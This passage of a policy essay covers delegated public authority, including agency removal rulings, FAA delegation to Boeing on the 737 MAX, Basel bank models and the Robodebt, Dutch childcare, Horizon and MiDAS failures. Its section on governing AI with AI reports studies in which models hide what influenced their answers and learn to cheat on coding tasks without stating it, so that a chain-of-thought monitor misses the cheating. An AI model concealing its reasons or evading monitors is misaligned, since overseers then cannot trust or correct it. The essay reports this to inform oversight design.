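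The public may also hear less about what goes wrong. Commissioners from the opposition party saw the same files as the majority and could alert the public to problems by publishing dissents. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that nothing now stops a president from firing them and leaving their seats empty. The FTC's only remaining commissioners are Republicans.

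These rulings are evidence against the last step of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, that people would be unable to reverse a loss of control. Judges ended one arrangement after forty years and another after ninety-one. But neither ruling returned the power to Congress, which had delegated it. Reversal was also fairly easy because the agencies' staff stayed in place and could follow new instructions. A president who took over an automated agency could give it new instructions too, without the risk that staff would resign, object or talk to a journalist. That would restore the president's control, but not necessarily anyone else's.

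### A required reason that may be a pretext

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. The law allows removal only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave her in office while the litigation continues. According to the ABA Journal, Roberts wrote that Congress had chosen to make the Federal Reserve independent and that any change "must come from Congress, not the courts". Congress had also chosen to protect the FTC, so the difference depends on history. The majority saw the Federal Reserve as a successor to two early national banks that presidents never fully controlled.

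The majority held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It didn't decide whether the allegation was sufficient cause. It reasoned that without a serious standard for cause, a president could use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates.

The White House then set up a committee of three Trump appointees to consider the allegations. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) dates the hearing to 14 December. Cook has declined to attend, and in ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) her lawyer calls the committee a façade for a decision already made. Whether or not he is right, anyone who must give a reason can arrange a procedure that produces one.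 The requirement to give a reason protects Cook only if a court later compares the stated reason with the evidence.

Courts can check an agency's stated reason for a decision against its internal records. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's claim that it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that the secretary had wanted the question before his staff looked for another department to request it.

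### Whether reasons can make up for expertise

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies these doctrines to AI systems, which may also know more than their supervisors and pursue something other than what their supervisors intended. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, for example to set the level of risk at which a company must test a new model thoroughly. An AI system could research and propose a level under clear guidance, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. The system would also have to consider and respond to public comments. People would largely keep some decisions for themselves, such as how the military may use autonomous AI.

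Caputo argues that procedure can partly make up for a reviewer's ignorance. Courts can check that an agency gave reasons and considered the evidence, even if they can't tell whether its decision was right. Caputo also thinks supervisors might eventually understand AI systems better than they understand human agencies, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

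The claim depends on whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by giving models exam questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If an improper factor decided 1,000 benefit claims and the model's explanations disclosed it 25% of the time, an official who read every explanation would find 250 of these cases and see only reasons that looked legitimate in the other 750.

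Planted hints may make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues used no hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then asked the reverse, and looked for cases where a model consistently gave the same answer to both questions and argued for it each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. These figures don't contradict the earlier ones, because the two studies measure different things and a model can give consistent answers while still leaving out what influenced it.

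An explanation can be false without any intent to deceive. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had presumably learned to explain arithmetic from human writing and learned to do arithmetic separately.

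Written reasoning can still be very useful to a supervisor. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A monitor that could read a model's chain of thought caught about 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught about 60%. But when they penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. An office that trains its software to give explanations reviewers like could therefore make those explanations less informative.

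All these models are now old, and newer ones may be more or less candid. A department would have to test how candid its own system is, and repeat the test after each update.

Caputo's claim is strongest where a reviewer can check a reason without trusting the system that gave it. Suppose software refuses an advance because the claimant has already had one, and the payment records confirm this. The refusal is correct whatever happened inside the model. If the reason given is instead that the claimant's statements seem unreliable, the reviewer may have nothing to check it against. Requiring reasons therefore protects people much better when a system applies definite rules to recorded facts than when it predicts fraud or assesses character.

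Nobody could make the commerce secretary decide again without his original motive, but an office can rerun a case through a model with one fact changed. It can change the claimant's nationality, then restore it and change the fact cited as the reason for refusal. If only the first change reverses the refusal, the stated reason is probably false. The test can miss a factor that nobody thought to change, or one that the model infers from other details, such as nationality from a name. It also requires the exact version of the model that made the decision, so a right to reasons will be more useful to a claimant if the department has to keep old versions and let the appeal tribunal test them.

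## The historical record: regulators that relied on firms' own inspectors and models

Checking an official reason against the records protects people only if the records are reliable, and regulators often get their records from the firms they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether aircraft are safe to fly based mostly on evidence that the manufacturers' own engineers have produced and checked. Bank supervisors have let large banks estimate how risky their own loans are. The regulators kept the legal right to refuse approval, but the firms gained much of the real authority over these decisions.

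### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft, so the law lets it appoint private individuals to act for it. A Boeing engineer with this authority can decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the safety rules. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that these appointees did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work, a figure that includes pilot examiners as well as engineers.

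The FAA used to choose the engineers itself, and they dealt directly with its technical staff. Under rules it adopted in 2005, the FAA authorises a whole company, which then picks and manages the people. Boeing gained this status in 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, its unit had about 1,500 employees, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. People outside the FAA had been doing most of the work for years, so the more important change was that the company now managed them, and an engineer who found a problem had to raise it inside a business that wanted to deliver the aircraft.

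Boeing's share of the work also grew during the MAX project, according to a history of the certification by the Department of Transportation's independent inspector general. Early on, the FAA let Boeing handle 28 of 87 certification plans, which set out how the company would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, Boeing was handling 79 of 91.

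The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It presented MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system, for use in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. A faulty reading from one sensor could now set it off repeatedly close to the ground.

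The FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they hadn't known.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with this authority, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

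In October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Missing information explains much of the FAA's original approval of the MAX, but not its decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash, when it had its own estimate of the risk and the power to ground the fleet.

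The House report blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The Democratic majority's staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The nonpartisan inspector general also found serious weaknesses. According to AVweb's summary, *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but the FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Auditors who checked only whether officials had followed procedure could therefore have passed this certification.

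### Taking a power back and returning it

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a large manufacturer nominates to act on the agency's behalf. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features. It can fine companies that interfere with employees acting on its behalf.

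These rules address what went wrong directly, but Boeing still employs the inspectors. An expert panel that the Act created reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, though managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general had doubted, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, whether the FAA could spot the next serious problem at the unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

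Firms can also influence a regulator that is watching them closely. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests while it was deciding, under intense public scrutiny, whether to let the 737 MAX fly again.

The FAA approves an aircraft design once, but it must also issue an airworthiness certificate for every aircraft built to that design. Boeing's employees used to issue these certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA took back this power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when it was worried about production quality (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Checking each finished aircraft against the approved design would not have revealed the MCAS fault, because the fault was in the design.

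The FAA's own checks didn't catch everything either. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. The aircraft was about ten weeks old, so it was certified while the FAA, not Boeing, was issuing the certificates. The bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, where an inspector of the finished aircraft could not see that they were missing.

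From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes an eight-month safety review before the decision. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, the stage at which they might have found the missing bolts.

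Alternating weeks is a good way to test a delegate because it lets the regulator compare results on similar aircraft. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, so they may have been unusually careful. Two sets of inspectors can also agree because both miss the same defect. The FAA would learn more if it continued to do the inspections itself in occasional weeks chosen at random.

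### How a lower estimate cuts a bank's capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed that a bank's capital should be at least 8% of its "risk-weighted" assets. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 million required €8 million of capital, however safe or risky the company was. This gave banks a reason to prefer riskier companies, which paid more interest and required no extra capital.

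Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default over the next year. A formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. The bank's supervisor had to approve the model, but the bank built and ran it.

Using the standard formula for an unsecured loan of €100 million, the capital requirement is:

| Estimated yearly default rate | Risk weight | Required capital |
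|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.1 million |
| 0.49% | 73% | €5.9 million |
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.2 million |

If the true rate is 0.54% and the bank's model gives 0.38%, the bank holds about €0.9 million too little capital. With €1 billion of capital, it could make about €19 billion of these loans instead of €16 billion. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering an estimate by a given amount saves more capital when the estimate is already low.

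### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new approach, but those banks made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others, although it reported estimates for both.

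| Loans by the 45 banks | Estimated default rate | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate sets the capital | 1.76% | 2.59% | 8.76% |
| Estimate doesn't set the capital | 2.62% | 2.17% | 7.92% |

The banks underestimated defaults only on loans where a low estimate saved them capital. They also charged more interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they reported.

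Because these averages could mislead if the two groups contained different borrowers, Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year. All banks were supposed to be estimating the same chance of default, but the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank needed. The gap was largest among the loans rated safest, where a lower estimate reduces required capital most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average chance of default of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower estimates for the same company. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on the unsecured part of all the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

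None of this requires fraud, and Behn and colleagues don't allege any. One innocent explanation is a version of the winner's curse. If several banks assess a company, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the loan, and the register records only that bank's estimate. This effect probably accounts for some of the gap, but it fits less well with the higher interest rates or the lower estimates from banks short of capital.

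### Why the supervisors didn't notice

Bank supervisors relied on the firms they regulated, much as the FAA did. They used data from the banks and had too few people for the job, since many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. They examined applications roughly in the order they arrived. Once they approved a model, it determined the capital required for every loan in its portfolio, although the bank had to validate the model each year.

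The underestimates were also hard for supervisors to spot because they were mostly in new loans. A supervisor could easily have noticed if banks had lowered their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, but banks didn't do that. By 2009, banks had underestimated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. A supervisor who looked at one model at a time had few defaults to judge it by and couldn't see the interest rates.

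In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who studies her options learns the truth about them. But however hard the FAA and the bank supervisors studied, they could learn only what the firms had recorded and chosen to pass on. An FAA engineer who read every page of Boeing's safety assessment would not have found the ten-second test. Checking more of what a firm supplies therefore gives a regulator little extra control, so it needs some evidence that the firm didn't produce.

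Another possible explanation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Officials may hope for jobs there, or may spend so much time with its staff that they adopt its view of what is reasonable. The House report describes FAA managers who overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Behn and colleagues found that their results on German supervisors fit capture and honest ignorance equally well. Extra staff would help an ignorant regulator but not necessarily a captured one. Distance may help with capture, since Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) report in *Model-Based Capital Regulation* that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are further away.

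### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules. Suppose that figure is €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need €4.4 billion of capital under its models alone and €5.8 billion with the floor.

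The floor works even if the supervisor does not know what is wrong with the models, but it is crude. A bank whose models give €80 billion when the true figure is €95 billion stays above the floor and keeps its saving. A bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold more capital than it needs, which brings back some of the old incentive to choose riskier borrowers.

Adoption has been slow and uneven. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, while Britain's version is scheduled to start in January 2027. US regulators have proposed going further. The largest US banks must now calculate their capital using both standard rules and their own models, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would replace this with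 a single, more detailed set of rules. Orrick (2026) explains that the change would end internal-model approaches for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, although banks could still use models for trading risks.

The American change is not yet final. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The March proposal set no deadline for banks to comply, which makes it hard for their risk teams to get resources for the work, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). The reforms have taken nearly twenty years from the introduction of Basel II in Germany to get this far, and banks have lobbied against them throughout.

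### The case for relying on firms

Regulators had little choice but to delegate some of this work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all certification itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the FAA would struggle to hire people who knew a new aircraft as well as its designers did. The safety record under delegation was also very good. Between early 2009 and January 2025, no large American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Delegation can't explain all of this record, but the record would be hard to explain if delegation made flying dangerous in general.

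The banks' models that supervisors had approved were slightly better than the others at telling riskier borrowers from safer ones, even though their risk estimates were too low overall. Banks that adopted the new approach also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, which presumably helped some of their customers. Behn and colleagues don't claim to show that the reform did more harm than good. They also doubt that models built by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted their lending to those models as well.

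This defence justifies letting firms do the technical work, but it is less convincing as a reason to let them produce nearly all the evidence about how well they did it. The FAA could have asked for the results of every simulator test of MCAS without 10,000 engineers, and a supervisor with a few analysts could have compared different banks' default estimates for the same company.

### What carries over to AI suppliers

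A public body that buys an AI system can end up in the FAA's position if the supplier designs the tests, runs them and decides which results to show. The body may have nobody able to question the results. The version in use may also differ from the one the body approved, as happened when Boeing expanded MCAS. Even without lying, a supplier can produce figures that make its product look better than it is. If a contract pays for a low error rate, the supplier will tend to improve whatever the buyer measures. Similarly, the banks' estimates went wrong mainly on loans made after those estimates began to determine how much capital the banks had to hold.

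In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. Boeing's engineers could make legal findings on the FAA's behalf, whereas an AI supplier normally has only a contract, and a buyer that hasn't become dependent on it can switch suppliers. Independent testing is also much cheaper. A benefits department can try a supplier's model, or an update to it, on old claims, and nobody gets hurt if it fails. The department often also knows how those claims turned out, so it may know more than the supplier about how the model performs on its claims.

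But the department's failures are harder to see than an air crash or an unpaid loan. If a wrongly refused claimant doesn't complain, the department records the refusal as correct. Old records can therefore contain the errors the test is supposed to find, so somebody has to investigate a sample of refusals from scratch.

The output floor suggests a way to limit how far a department relies on a supplier's results. The department could have its staff check fewer cases when the results are good, but never fewer than a fixed minimum, which it would set without using the supplier's figures. The minimum would waste some money whenever the software was as good as the supplier said, but it would also keep some staff practised at checking cases.

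## Official inquiries into automated government decisions that went wrong

A department whose records don't show its wrong decisions can repeat the same mistake for years. This happened on a large scale in Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the US state of Michigan. Because inquiries, courts and auditors later obtained internal emails and test results, these four cases show in unusual detail how the people in charge of a system failed to correct it. Almost all of the software applied fixed rules, kept accounts or gave simple risk scores, so the cases are evidence about institutions more than about advanced AI.

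### Robodebt: how an honest report became a debt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to find people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. The benefit depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied a total for the year, so the scheme spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight, invited the person to disprove any gap, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

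Suppose a student has no work from July to December and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July–December, on benefit | January–June, in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$2,000 |
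| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$50 | not claimed |

She reported every dollar correctly, but the formula gives an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty would bring the demand to A$6,435. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and its errors mostly go against claimants because people tend to claim benefits when they earn least. The welfare researcher Peter Whiteford, who warned about this in 2017, recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that" in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

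Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. They also reviewed mismatches by hand. Robodebt dropped that review and left claimants to find the evidence, sometimes for work they had done as far back as 2010. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people didn't respond. When people didn't provide evidence, the scheme used their average income to establish a debt.

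*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Several people killed themselves after receiving demands.

### What officials knew

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that there were warnings about the scheme before it began. According to a summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Department of Human Services found in 2014 that just over 95% of debts calculated by income averaging differed from the amount its staff calculated by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be lawful. Officials then removed the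 references to averaging from the proposal to ministers, which stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". Cabinet's spending committee approved it in March 2015.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported her concerns to her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. That March, a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal, so the ruling changed one person's debt but not the scheme. An appeal would have made the case public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out. The manager of the appeals branch hadn't read the ruling. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she says that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year, which is about 33 per person.

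The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in the same months. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with a false account of how the scheme had changed. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments later cited his report to defend the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised against averaging, and the department left that advice in draft for more than a year.

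Two claimants, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, then took the government to court. The Solicitor-General confirmed on 24 September 2019 that the method was unlawful, and the minister learned of this five weeks later. On 19 November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. It had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.8 billion. The Royal Commission put the actual savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million.

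Cabinet and the Ombudsman lost control to officials who hid what they knew. The department understood its formula, which was simple enough to check on paper, and could have stopped using it at any time. Once the minister gave the order, stopping took 11 days. The software mattered because it let a small group of officials act on a bad legal argument against hundreds of thousands of people without needing a caseworker to agree each time.

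### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands could claim an advance from the tax authority for childcare costs. From 2013, the authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that a lack of Dutch citizenship raised the score. An official reviewed the riskiest applications but received no explanation of the scores, and so couldn't check why the model had flagged them.

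The interpretation of the law probably did more damage than the model. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year, with the state paying €9,000 and the parents owing €1,000. If the parents could document only €900 of their share, the authority could demand the whole €9,000 back. Parents had to document every payment, and the authority often didn't specify in its letters which document was missing. Officials also judged that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary repayment plan, and families lost homes and jobs.

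These parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court agreed with the all-or-nothing reading. In its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament, which had demanded tough action on fraud. The government resigned in January 2021.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

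### Horizon

In 1999, the government-owned British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran, in its branches. Local managers, known as subpostmasters, entered their sales and counted their cash, and Horizon calculated how much cash there should be. Bugs sometimes made that figure too high, so money appeared to be missing when it wasn't.

The Post Office required subpostmasters to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Until 2005, they could set a disputed sum aside while someone investigated it. The Post Office then removed that option, so they had to accept Horizon's figure in some form before starting the next trading period. The Post Office could then use the accepted account against them.

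Lee Castleton rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls at his Post Office branch in Yorkshire. When the Post Office sued him for about £25,000, the judge held that he had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. Castleton had no lawyer at the trial and couldn't examine Fujitsu's systems. He lost in 2007, and a costs bill of £321,000 bankrupted him. In criminal cases, the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

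Courts convicted more than 900 people, mostly in cases the Post Office brought itself. Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else had the problem. Alan Bates, who had questioned Horizon since 2000, found others who had it, and in 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known about bugs and failed to tell the courts. Prosecutions largely stopped, but most of the people already convicted didn't learn why.

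Bates and 554 others sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had created false shortfalls many times. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by law in May 2024, about 25 years after Horizon was first installed.

The Post Office understood its software much less well than the Australian department understood its formula. It depended on Fujitsu to say whether a shortfall was real, much as the US aviation regulator depended on Boeing, and Fujitsu had a contract to protect. But ignorance doesn't excuse what the Post Office did after its own lawyer warned it in 2013.

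### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff. The system compared claims with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could average a worker's earnings over a whole period, in this case three months, so a person who had lost a job halfway through seemed to have earned money while claiming benefits.

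MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person did not answer within ten days, MiDAS issued a fraud determination. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, so a mistaken overpayment claim of $5,000 became a demand for $25,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the state's own review found errors in 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made with no human involvement. A person had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong, bringing the total to about 44,000 false findings of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure how much human review helped. But a 44% error rate means that some human involvement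 gave claimants very little protection.

Lawyers at legal charities and a University of Michigan clinic noticed that many of their clients had received the same kind of letter. They helped bring a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that summer. This was the quickest correction of the four. Compensation took longer because the state argued that people could not sue it for damages. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022, and a judge approved a $20 million settlement in 2024.

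### Why so many complaints changed so little

| Case | Earliest harm | Practice stopped | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | 2019 | Refunds from 2020, largest settlement approved in 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2005 | 2019 | Unfinished in late 2026 |
| Horizon | 1999 | About 2015, when Post Office prosecutions ended | Unfinished in mid-2026 |
| MiDAS | 2013 | 2015 | Refunds from 2017, damages settlement approved in 2024 |

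These cases should have suited the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described, which relies on complaints from those affected, because the victims knew they had lost money. Thousands did complain. The helplines, caseworkers and tribunals that received their complaints could settle individual cases but had no duty to check whether many others had the same problem.

Settling cases one by one can protect a faulty system. If 2% of the people whom Robodebt pursued had appealed and all of them had won, the department would still have kept about A$737 million of the A$752 million. The appeals would also have settled the cases of the people most likely to challenge the department in a public court. The Royal Commission concluded that, on a failure of this size, the "availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression". It recommended setting up a system to identify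 important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials, and publishing rulings that matter beyond one case.

All four institutions also put the burden of proof on the person with the worse records. A claimant had to find old payslips, a parent had to document every payment to a childminder, and a subpostmaster had to find a bug in software that Fujitsu controlled. If 1,000 people who owe nothing receive a demand and 60% of them fail to answer, treating silence as proof of debt produces 600 false debts. Requiring the department to prove its case first might produce hardly any, though it would also leave some real debts uncollected.

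The mistakes also looked like good results. The Australian budget counted false debts as savings, false shortfalls brought cash into the Post Office, and the Dutch anti-fraud team had to recover enough money to justify its cost. Overpayments of the same size would have alarmed the finance ministry. An office that judges its software by how much money it recovers can therefore expect to discover errors in its own favour last. The random control group in the British benefit-advance model is a partial remedy, provided that someone independent decides which flagged cases were fraud.

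Managers had also usually removed the people who might have objected. Australia stopped having experienced staff review mismatches by hand, and Michigan reduced its staff. When Robodebt's online process failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of inexperienced temporary workers to answer enquiries, and some felt unprepared for the job.

### The cost of putting it right

The Australian government stopped Robodebt within days of the minister's order, but it was still compensating people seven years later. It refunded A$746 million, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*. SBS News reported that a first class action led to a further settlement of A$112 million, from which about 45% of recipients got less than A$100.

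Evidence from the Royal Commission then helped lawyers reopen that settlement. On 23 June 2026 a federal judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that had financed the case then appealed.

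To pay people faster, the Dutch government offered recognised victims a flat €30,000 without first working out each family's loss. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, which would amount to at least €600 million. Officials had warned about this internally, but senior civil servants and politicians ignored them, which also delayed help for the real victims. The redress scheme, itself a large administrative system, repeated a failure of the system it was meant to repair.

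1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) reports that the Dutch had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases by mid-2026. Many families were still claiming for further damage, however. In September, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that one foundation was handling about 300 of these claims a month and needed to handle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. In October, Palmen told parliament that each extra year would cost about €200 million. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) says the government already expected to miss the target.

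Some affected families had children taken into care, a harm that is hard to value in money. The government had promised to review all of those files, but the review is not going ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling, which could lead to many similar claims (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

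In Britain, the subpostmasters' 2019 settlement was £57.75 million, but most of it went to legal and funding costs. The government has since set up several compensation schemes. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) calls the process slow and adversarial. In June 2026 a committee of MPs told ministers to clear the remaining claims in the largest scheme by the end of the year and urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

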